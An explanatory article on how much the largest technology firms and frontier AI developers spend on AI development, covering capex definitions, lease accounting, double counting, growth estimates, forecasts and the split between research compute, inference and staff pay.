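# Spending on AI Development by the Largest Technology Firms, and Its Effects on Progress and Concentration

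## What counts as spending on AI development?

Spending on AI development is the money companies spend to create artificial intelligence systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of it pays for specialized chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that runs them. The rest pays for staff, data and overheads. A few very large American technology companies buy most of the hardware, and the research group Epoch AI estimates from their filings that their investment grew by about 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. This growth raises the questions of how much of the recent progress in AI is due to spending, and whether development now requires so much money that all but a few firms are shut out. The answers depend on which spending one counts, and that is hard to work out from company accounts.

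### Chip makers, hyperscalers and frontier developers

The industry has three layers. Chip makers design the processors, and the largest, Nvidia, supplies most of the world's AI computing power. Hyperscalers own data centers on the largest scale. The term here means Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These companies fill their data centers with chips and either use the machines themselves or rent them out over the internet, which is called cloud computing. Frontier developers train the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

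Customers pay the developers, the developers pay the hyperscalers for computing, and the hyperscalers pay the chip makers. Epoch AI estimates that around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from the five hyperscalers. It calculates that the same five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Some companies work in more than one layer, however. Alphabet works in all three, since Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centers and owns Google DeepMind. Meta owns data centers and trains models in them. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented data center capacity. SpaceX owns a frontier developer, SpaceXAI, and the large Colossus data centers, and it rents some of their capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX's stock-market prospectus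 records a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

A developer uses computing power, or compute, in two ways. Research compute goes into making models, which includes running experiments, generating data, and training, in which a computer adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The final training run produces the model that the company releases, after many smaller runs. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The same chips can often do either job, so nobody can tell from a purchase order whether a server will be used for research or for customers.

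### The terms in the accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft added $68 billion of physical assets, net of those it retired. Epoch AI calculated from the company's filings that servers and other IT equipment made up 57% of the increase and buildings 39%. An expense, by contrast, is a cost that a company deducts from its profit for the period, such as wages, electricity or rent.

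Companies record capex as an expense gradually, through depreciation. A company that buys a server for $60,000 and expects to use it for six years subtracts $10,000 from its profit in each of those years, rather than $60,000 in the first. Six years is the usual figure for servers. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The rest went to data centers, which have lives of seven to 40 years (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Whether AI chips stay useful for six years is disputed.

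Research and development expense covers the cost of creating new products, including researchers' pay and the computers they use, whether rented or owned and depreciated. Cost of revenue is a separate line in the accounts that covers delivering what the company already sells. In 2025, OpenAI's research and development expense was $19.18 billion and its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, out of total costs of $34 billion. These figures come from audited accounts that Zitron obtained (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026) and the Financial Times verified.

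A finance lease is a rental so close to a purchase that accountants treat it as one. The company records the data center as an asset and the future payments as a debt, although little cash changes hands at signing. Under an operating lease, the company records the rent as an expense each year. US rules use several tests to classify leases, including whether the contract covers most of the asset's remaining life. Companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year contract on a building with 15 years of life left is therefore a finance lease. If the building had 25 years left, the same contract would cover only 60% of its life and could qualify as an operating lease.

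A purchase commitment is a contract to buy or rent something in the future, and most of the amount committed does not yet appear as debt. Alphabet reported $924 billion of such commitments at the end of September 2026.

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for new long-lived assets, and free cash flow is what remains after it has paid for them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic generated $3.93 billion from operations in the first half of 2026 and spent $482 million on capex, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Over the same six months, Anthropic recorded a net loss of about $80 billion, nearly all of it from the revaluation of financial instruments that investors held, which used no cash. Alphabet, by contrast, is highly profitable, but its free cash flow in the third quarter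 of 2026 was minus $9.1 billion, mainly because it paid for $51.4 billion of capex in cash, only a small part of which had been deducted from its profits as depreciation.

### One purchase in two sets of accounts

Suppose a cloud company pays $6 billion for servers at the start of a year, depreciates them over six years, and rents all of them to an AI developer for $1.5 billion a year. For simplicity, the table leaves out electricity, staff, buildings and tax.

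| $ billion | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company: capex | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Cloud company: rent received | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cloud company: depreciation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Cloud company: profit (rent minus depreciation) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Cloud company: free cash flow (rent minus capex) | −4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Developer: expense | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
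| Capex plus developer's expense | 7.5 | 1.5 | 15.0 |

The cloud company makes a profit in the first year but still pays out $4.5 billion more than it takes in. The developer has no capex. It books the rent as research and development expense when it uses the servers to train models, and as cost of revenue when it uses them to answer paying customers. Moving half the machines from one use to the other would change the developer's accounts but not the cloud company's.

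The last row counts the same servers twice. Adding the cloud company's $6 billion to the developer's $1.5 billion gives $7.5 billion for the industry's AI spending in the first year, but the $1.5 billion is what the developer paid to use the servers that the $6 billion bought. Over six years the same addition gives $15 billion, although the machines cost $6 billion and the developer paid $9 billion to use them. Also adding the chip maker's revenue from the sale would count part of the cost a third time. Double counting can happen within a single company too. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's own servers, there is no outside rent to count, but the servers' depreciation still ends up among Alphabet's expenses, so adding Alphabet's capex to its research expense can count those servers twice.

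Adding Microsoft's capex to OpenAI's costs would overstate the total outlay by billions of dollars, because Microsoft's capex already includes the servers it bought to do OpenAI's work, some of them probably in earlier years. In 2025 OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion, about half of all its costs. OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of that as research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely refers to the cost of training its models. It booked another $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, and the small remainder went under sales, marketing and administration.

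Some developers do not publicly separate what they spend on research from what they spend on serving customers. Anthropic reports a single expense called "compute and infrastructure", which came to $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, notes that this expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, so readers cannot use it to calculate what Anthropic earns on each request. Anthropic is also starting to buy some chips itself, for data centers that others operate. The cost of those chips will appear as capex and depreciation instead of rent, so Anthropic's capex will jump even if it uses no more computing power than it would have rented.

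### Why no hyperscaler publishes a figure for AI

None of the five hyperscalers states how much it spends on AI development, and probably none could separate that spending cleanly from the rest. Their data centers also run ordinary cloud customers' databases and websites, and Alphabet's and Meta's run the systems that choose which advertisements people see. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses and delivery. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the third quarter of 2026. Some of the hyperscalers' capex only replaces worn-out equipment. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft has named such replacement, along with AI demand, as a reason for its rising capex.

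Even within the cloud business, spending on AI is hard to separate from other spending. Amazon told investors in October 2026 that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking. If an AI agent sends thousands of queries to a conventional database, the servers behind that database are arguably AI infrastructure too, though accountants would not classify them that way.

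Research and development expense is no better a measure. At Microsoft it covers Windows, Office and video games along with AI, and the accounts do not split it by technology. The companies do tell investors that capex is rising because of AI. Epoch AI relies on those statements when it attributes the growth to AI, and it says that the exact share is not available. The attribution seems safe for the increase since 2023 but is much less safe for total capex, because these companies were already spending heavily on data centers before the AI boom.

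### What each company means by capex

The hyperscalers define capex differently. The table shows what each includes in the capex figure it gives investors, based on Epoch AI's comparison and, for Amazon, on the "cash CapEx" measure the company uses for its 2026 forecast.

| Company | What its headline capex includes | Fiscal year ends |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cash payments, new finance leases, and equipment received but not yet paid for | June |
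| Meta | Cash payments and repayments of principal on finance leases | December |
| Alphabet | Cash payments only | December |
| Amazon | Cash payments only | December |
| Oracle | Cash payments only | May |

The effect can be large. For a ten-year finance lease worth $10 billion, Microsoft would add the full amount to its capex when the lease began, Meta would add roughly $1 billion a year as it paid down the debt, and Alphabet would add nothing. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's capex by its own definition was more than $145 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Its cash payments for property and equipment that year were about $116 billion.

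A company can also change its reported capex without changing what it builds. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the life over which it depreciates data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. As a result, more of its future data center leases will count as operating leases rather than finance leases, and operating leases are excluded from capex. Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 dropped from $190 billion to about $175 billion, CFO Dive reported, though Fortune (2026) noted that the investment itself stayed the same size. Three months later Microsoft cut the forecast by another $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This second cut reflected a real delay, but a reader who saw only the headline numbers could not have distinguished it from the first.

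Epoch AI avoids most of this by ignoring the companies' own totals. American securities law requires listed companies to attach standard machine-readable labels to the figures in their quarterly and annual reports. Epoch uses these labels to extract each hyperscaler's cash payments for property and equipment and the value of its new finance leases, then adds them up by calendar quarter. Oracle's fiscal quarters, unlike Microsoft's, don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch assigns each to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, Oracle's September to November 2025 quarter becomes the fourth quarter of 2025. Where a report gives only a running total for the year, Epoch subtracts the earlier quarters.

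The resulting series is the most consistent available, but it has some weaknesses. Meta and Oracle do not label new leases directly, so Epoch infers them from changes in the leased assets on their books and may miss some. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by about $16 billion in the second half of 2025, and the series counts those purchases only when Microsoft pays for them. The series also omits operating leases, so Microsoft's change of July 2026 will lower Epoch's figures as well as Microsoft's own. Part of any slowdown in Microsoft's figures from the second half of 2026 may therefore be due to accounting.

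When Epoch AI compares spending with operating cash flow, it uses a narrower measure that excludes finance leases, since they take little cash at the start. Two Epoch figures for the same companies and quarter can therefore both be correct even if they differ.

### Three measures of spending

There are three partial measures of spending on AI development and no complete one. Hyperscaler capex is the best documented, because it comes from filings and, for full years, from audited accounts. It measures how fast the stock of machines and buildings is growing. It also includes equipment unrelated to AI and AI chips that frontier developers don't use. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

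Developers' total spending is everything a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic spends in a year, including staff and compute. It is a closer measure of spending on AI development, though it includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. No comparable total exists for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI division, because their parent companies do not report their costs separately.

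Research compute is closest to what most people mean by AI development. It can be expressed in dollars, as in the $4.1 billion above, or in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power that five frontier developers use for research and for inference, whether they own or rent the chips. This allows a like-for-like comparison of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which dollar accounts do not. But measuring computing power relies more on estimates, because developers seldom disclose how they divide their chips between research and customers.

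## How much do the largest technology companies spend, and how fast is it growing?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid about $379 billion in cash for property and equipment in 2025. That was two and a half times what they paid in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In the twelve months to September 2026 they paid about $615 billion. Capital spending at Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, is much lower but also growing quickly.

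The table counts only cash payments for property and equipment, because the companies' headline capex figures are not comparable. This definition leaves out finance leases, which matters most for Microsoft.

| $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total of the four | Oracle (year to May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63.7 | 31.5 | about 25 | 31.4 | about 152 | under 10 |
| 2023 | 52.7 | 32.3 | about 35 | 27.3 | about 147 | under 10 |
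| 2024 | 83.0 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 37.3 | 228 | about 7 |
| 2025 | 131.8 | 91.4 | 83.1 | 72.2 | 379 | about 21 |
| Year to September 2026 | 210.7 | about 160 | 135.9 | 108 | about 615 | about 50 (plan for the year to May 2026) |

The figures vary in quality. Amazon's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from its audited annual report (Amazon, 2026), and its 2022 figure comes from Finspry's *Amazon.com Cash Flow Statement Analysis*. Alphabet's annual figures are filing data collected in edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*. Microsoft's audited fiscal years end in June, so its calendar-year totals are sums of quarterly figures. The 2024 total comes from Weiss Ratings' *Microsoft Corporation* and the 2025 total from OpenCapital's *Microsoft MSFT Cash Flow Statement*, while the totals for the two earlier years are approximate.

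The Meta and Oracle columns come from the weakest source, an anonymous compilation titled *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*. Some of its Oracle figures are inconsistent with one another, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Its 2025 figure for Meta includes principal repayments on finance leases, but its 2024 figure seems to exclude them, so the table probably overstates Meta's growth in 2025 by a few percentage points.

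Including finance leases raises the spending total but hardly changes its growth rate. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which includes them, puts the same four companies' spending at $416 billion in 2025, up 66% from $251 billion in 2024. The table's total also rose 66%. Microsoft accounts for nearly all of the $37 billion difference between the two totals for 2025.

At most of these companies, the surge began well after ChatGPT's release. Amazon and Meta cut their capex in 2023, and Alphabet's barely changed. According to Platformonomics, Google took more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up its building materially, despite having a global fleet of data centers and experienced purchasing teams. Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, sped up first. Capex had also grown rapidly before the AI boom. Amazon's rose from $16.9 billion in 2019 to $61.1 billion in 2021, by Finspry's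 figures.

### Epoch AI's growth estimate

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* estimates the combined capex of all five hyperscalers at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, with growth of about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. These figures include new finance leases as well as cash spending.

Epoch AI estimated the growth rate by using ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the five companies' combined capex in each of the eleven quarters from the second of 2023 to the last of 2025. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the slope of the line gives the growth rate. The result was 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate, spending grows about 14.5% a quarter and doubles about every 15 months. It grows 3.9-fold over the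 ten quarters from the first data point to the last, which is the basis for "quadrupled" in the title. When Epoch AI repeated the exercise with cash payments alone, and with data through the first quarter of 2026, the rate was about 70%.

The confidence interval is narrow because the quarterly figures lie close to the trend line. It does not account for the choice of starting date, which matters more. Spring 2023 was a low point, when Amazon and Meta were cutting back. In the table above, the four companies' total grew by about 60% a year from 2023 to 2025, but by only 36% a year from 2022 to 2025. "About 70% a year" fairly describes growth since GPT-4 but overstates growth since 2022, and it is not in itself a reason to expect the same rate in future.

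Epoch AI extended its trend line by one year, to a combined $770 billion in 2026, but added that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. Dividing $770 billion by 1.72, the trend's annual growth factor, gives about $450 billion for 2025, so the trend line was somewhat below the headline figure of half a trillion dollars.

### The third quarter of 2026

Fitzgerald counts just over $210 billion of capex at the four largest spenders between July and September 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier. The table shows his figures alongside the companies' full-year forecasts. The companies define capex differently, and the figures and forecasts follow their own definitions, except that Fitzgerald adds finance leases to Amazon's quarterly figure.

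| $ billion | Capex, Q3 2026 | Change from Q3 2025 | Forecast for 2026, start of year | Forecast for 2026, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | +84% | over 640 | 720–740 |

The figures for Alphabet and Microsoft match the company results reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). For Amazon, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion. The other $2.8 billion is probably finance leases.

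Subtracting the other three companies' growth from the total implies that Microsoft's capital expenditure grew about 30%, the slowest of the four, but its cash payments more than doubled. They reached $39.4 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, up 103% from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to OpenCapital. Microsoft's headline figure also includes finance leases and equipment not yet paid for, which made up a much larger share of it a year earlier. New finance leases in the quarter came to $7.4 billion. Roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

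The Amazon figure needs the opposite correction, because part of its increase came from outside the cloud business. Fitzgerald puts AWS's share at over 73%, but it is 65% by his own numbers, which leaves $27.6 billion for the rest of Amazon. His growth rates imply that the rest of Amazon spent only about $11 billion in both the previous quarter and the third quarter of 2025. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that the company's capital budget includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Some of the semiconductors may well be for AI, but excluding all spending outside AWS lowers the four companies' growth over the year from 84% to about 77%.

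### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The companies raised their 2026 spending forecasts in steps. Alphabet increased its forecast from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion after the first quarter (FactSet, 2026), and to $195–205 billion by July. Meta raised its range three times, though in October it moved only the lower end. Only Microsoft cut its forecast in October, by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to outside suppliers delivering capacity late.

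If the four companies meet their October forecasts and Oracle spends roughly the $50 billion it planned for its last fiscal year, the five will spend between $770 billion and $790 billion in 2026. That total almost exactly matches Epoch AI's trend line, which had looked too steep in February, although the definitions differ.

Amazon's forecast of $220 billion for calendar year 2026 is hard to reconcile with its recent spending. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, so its net purchases of property and equipment were $210.7 billion. To meet the forecast, it could spend only about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, which is about $9 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025 but far below the $75.9 billion it spent in the third quarter. Either its spending will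 drop sharply in the fourth quarter or the total will exceed the forecast. Alphabet, by contrast, would need to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, well above its record third quarter, to reach its forecast range.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly", though neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would be 35% to 39% more than the 2026 forecasts, about half the recent growth rate of 72%. Another year at 72% would bring the total to roughly $1.25 trillion. According to FactSet, analysts currently expect growth to peak in 2026, but they have repeatedly raised their estimates and moved the peak later. Future spending will depend heavily on how the companies finance it, since capex has been growing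 faster than the cash their businesses generate.

### Research expense has grown much more slowly

Spending appears to grow more slowly when measured by the research and development expense in the companies' accounts. Alphabet's rose 55%, from $39.5 billion in 2022 to $61.1 billion in 2025, while its capex nearly tripled. Alphabet still spent more on research and development than on capex in 2022, but by 2025 its capex was about 50% higher.

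Amazon does not report a separate research expense. Its nearest equivalent is a broader line called "technology and infrastructure", which came to $108.5 billion in 2025. The table shows both companies' figures as a share of revenue, calculated from their annual accounts.

| Share of revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: research and development | 14.8% | 14.1% | 15.2% |
| Alphabet: capex | 10.5% | 15.0% | 22.7% |
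| Amazon: technology and infrastructure | 14.9% | 13.9% | 15.1% |
| Amazon: capex | 9.2% | 13.0% | 18.4% |

At both companies, research and development expense has roughly kept pace with revenue, while capex has doubled as a share of revenue. The gap is wider at Microsoft, where research and development expense rose by 9%, to $35.6 billion, in the year to June 2026, while cash capex rose by 79%. Microsoft attributes the increase in research and development expense mainly to computing capacity, AI staff and data, but the expense still fell slightly as a share of revenue.

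One reason for the gap is that depreciation lags years behind purchases. Alphabet's depreciation of property and equipment was $21.1 billion in 2025, less than a quarter of what it paid for new assets that year, so most of the cost of the recent purchases has yet to appear in any expense. The other reason is that much of the capex will never count as research, because the equipment is used for other things. Microsoft's research expense includes the cost of training AI models and the depreciation of equipment used for research, but its cost of revenue includes the servers that it rents to customers or uses to answer their requests.

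Salaries also slow the growth of research expense, because they make up a large part of it and have grown far more slowly than 70% a year. Judged from research expense alone, the AI boom would look like established companies growing at an ordinary pace.

### How large the sums are

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS spent $51.1 billion on capex, more than its $46.0 billion in sales. The ratios for whole companies are lower, since their other businesses need less equipment. Early in 2026, CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* forecast that the year's capex would equal 86% of Oracle's sales, 54% of Meta's, 47% of Microsoft's, 46% of Alphabet's and a quarter of Amazon's, and called such levels "seemingly untenable". These estimates depended on forecasts of both spending and revenue, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have since raised their spending plans. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue*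 finds that the five companies' combined capex grew more than twice as fast as their combined revenue between 2021 and mid-2026.

The five companies' share of all capex in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US-listed companies, rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Brokers' forecasts imply that it will reach 52% by 2028.

US gross domestic product (GDP) was roughly $30 trillion in 2025, so the four companies' cash capex that year equaled about 1.2% of GDP. Their forecasts for 2026 come to between 2% and 2.5%. The spending adds less than these percentages to US GDP, because the companies build some of their data centers abroad and import much of the equipment.

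Fitzgerald used to compare the technology companies with energy, telecommunications and chip manufacturing, industries known for heavy investment. In his review of 2025, he dropped the comparison as no longer useful. Meta, the smallest spender of the four, had outspent the oil company Saudi Aramco, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the three big US telecoms companies combined, in each case by tens of billions of dollars. These figures cover one year's capex in current dollars, so they don't show how today's spending compares with the railway or telephone booms.

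The four companies took about 25 years to spend their first trillion dollars on capex. Their running total reached $1.6 trillion by the end of 2025 and over $2 trillion by September 2026. They spent about a quarter of that total, without adjusting for inflation, in the first nine months of 2026.

Chinese companies appear to spend much less. Press reports cited in *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* put AI infrastructure spending by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at $20–25 billion in 2025. That is about a third of Meta's capex that year, and no more than Amazon now spends in a month. These figures are only roughly comparable because ByteDance is private and doesn't publish such accounts, the estimate covers AI infrastructure rather than all capex, and most of the machines serve ByteDance's own apps, whereas Amazon and Microsoft rent much of theirs to customers.

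### Forecasts have been too low

Worldwide data center capex grew by 57% in 2025, to $726 billion, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026). That was the fastest growth recorded by Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm that has tracked this spending since 2014. The total includes spending by hyperscalers, other cloud companies, and businesses that run their own servers. Dell'Oro now expects growth of more than 50% in 2026, which would take the total past $1 trillion. A year earlier, it had expected the total to reach that mark only in 2029.

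The 2025 figures imply a total of about $460 billion in 2024. Reaching the old forecast of $1 trillion by 2029 would therefore have required growth of about 17% a year. That is fast for most industries, so the forecast was not obviously too low. But Dell'Oro wrongly expected growth to return to a more normal rate just as it was speeding up.

The four big US cloud companies contributed most to the forecast's error. Their data center capex rose by 76% in 2025, to over $340 billion, according to Dell'Oro figures that Buckley cites in *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. This total is lower than the $379 billion in the first table above because it excludes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to data centers.

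The companies also underestimated their own spending. According to *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, Alphabet began 2025 expecting to spend $75 billion and spent $91.4 billion, while Amazon indicated about $105 billion and spent $128 billion, net of sales and incentives. Both exceeded their forecasts by 22%. The 2026 forecasts had already risen by about 13% to 16% between January and October. On this record, the companies' forecasts are better read as a floor than as a central estimate, though Microsoft's delayed deliveries show that capacity shortages can also hold spending below plan.

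Some of the extra spending went on higher prices. Baron Fung, an analyst at Dell'Oro, told Network World that the price of memory, which can make up as much as half the cost of a server, had risen by double-digit percentages, and that hyperscalers had blamed component prices for part of the increase in their capex. Smaller buyers responded by buying fewer servers or keeping old ones for longer. The hyperscalers could afford to pay more and took a larger share of the servers on sale, but higher prices will have made their computing power grow less than their spending.

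## What do the frontier developers spend, and on what?

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, and Anthropic spent about as much in the first nine months of 2026. Compute was the largest expense for both companies. Both totals are small compared with the hyperscalers' capex. OpenAI's figures come from accounts and investor documents leaked to the press. Anthropic published its own in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did the same when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

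### OpenAI

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for other research compute, but the cost of that other compute was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for 2024. Because OpenAI rented nearly all of its hardware, the $7 billion was in effect its whole compute budget.

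OpenAI's accounts cover all of its costs, including staff and marketing. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. The Information reported on those documents, and *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) summarizes its report in Chinese. The last two cost lines are partly or wholly what remains after subtracting the other costs from the total.

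| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly inference) | 2.7 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 | 2.9, with other costs |
| Other | 0.9 | 1.6 | – |
| Total costs | 12.5 | 34.0 | 15.0 |
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 | 9.3 |

OpenAI spent more on research and development than it earned in revenue in all three periods. Its revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and its costs 2.7-fold, so TechSpot's conclusion that the costs are rising faster than the business is true in dollars but not in percentage terms. Revenue also beat the company's target of $10 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The fastest-growing cost was sales and marketing, which rose fivefold.

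OpenAI spent $3.40 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and about $2.60 in 2025, but the ratio did not improve further in the first quarter of 2026. Its research expense in that quarter was nearly 80% above the quarterly average for 2025. At that quarter's pace, research and cost of revenue would together total $48 billion for 2026. Some of that is staff pay, but if both expenses keep growing, a compute bill near $50 billion for the year is plausible.

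### Anthropic

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was about $7.3 billion in 2025, well above the $4.6 billion in revenue reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

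The table breaks the first nine months of 2026 into quarters, using unaudited figures. Revenue and operating results come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The second-quarter compute cost comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and the third-quarter compute cost from Sacra. The remaining entries follow by subtraction, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

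| $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| All other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Anthropic spent $1.04 for each dollar of revenue over these nine months, far less than OpenAI. But in the third quarter its compute cost rose by about 75% while its revenue rose by 47%. Short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion, just over half of that quarter's compute cost. Anthropic told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Part of the increase therefore came from a higher price per chip-hour, so the company's computing power grew by less than its spending.

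Other costs in the third quarter included a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. The totals exclude compute that the companies have committed to buy later. OpenAI had about $665 billion of such commitments at the end of 2025, and Anthropic now has $895 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

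### Research compute, inference and staff

The table compares Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending in 2025 with its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, which come from the two companies' prospectuses. The columns cover periods of different lengths, so only the shares are comparable, not the dollar amounts.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
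| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

Research compute is the largest single item at all three companies. Spending on inference varies much more, and it varies with revenue. Z.ai, which had few paying customers in early 2025, used 95% of its compute budget for research. The share was 79% at MiniMax and about 60% at Anthropic. At OpenAI, research took about 74% of compute spending in 2024 and about 64% of what the company paid Microsoft in 2025 for research and for serving customers. The two OpenAI figures come from different kinds of documents, so part of the fall may not be real, but one would expect the share to fall as a developer gains customers.

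The Anthropic column is the weakest. Epoch AI calls it "somewhat speculative" because it depends on press accounts of the company's internal projections in December 2025. The revenue estimate was within 2% of the final figure, and Epoch AI's two compute items add up to $6.8 billion, compared with the $7.3 billion that Anthropic later reported in its prospectus for compute and infrastructure. The compute total was therefore about right, but the split between research and inference remains unconfirmed.

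That split has probably changed a good deal since. Epoch AI derived the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers took 60% of revenue. At the same margin, serving customers would have cost Anthropic $19.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than its entire compute and infrastructure expense, including research. Unless much of the cost of serving customers falls outside that expense, inference must now take a much smaller share of revenue than in 2025.

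### Researchers' pay

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public estimate of what staff contribute to the cost of a model, though it is now old. It covers OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. For each model, it multiplies the number of contributors, taken from the model's paper, by a guess at how much of their time they spent on it and by typical pay. The pay figure averages data from two websites that collect salary reports, one of which supplied data on software engineers at Google. The median pay estimate was $330,000 a year including stock, with a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000.

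On these assumptions, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing each model. Gemini Ultra was at the top of the range, perhaps because its paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little. According to the study, its pay figures may be especially unreliable for young companies such as OpenAI, whose stock was hard to value.

Staff now seem to cost less relative to compute, at least at the small companies. In Epoch AI's figures, pay makes up 25% of the combined cost of staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, even though it includes the pay of employees who do no research.

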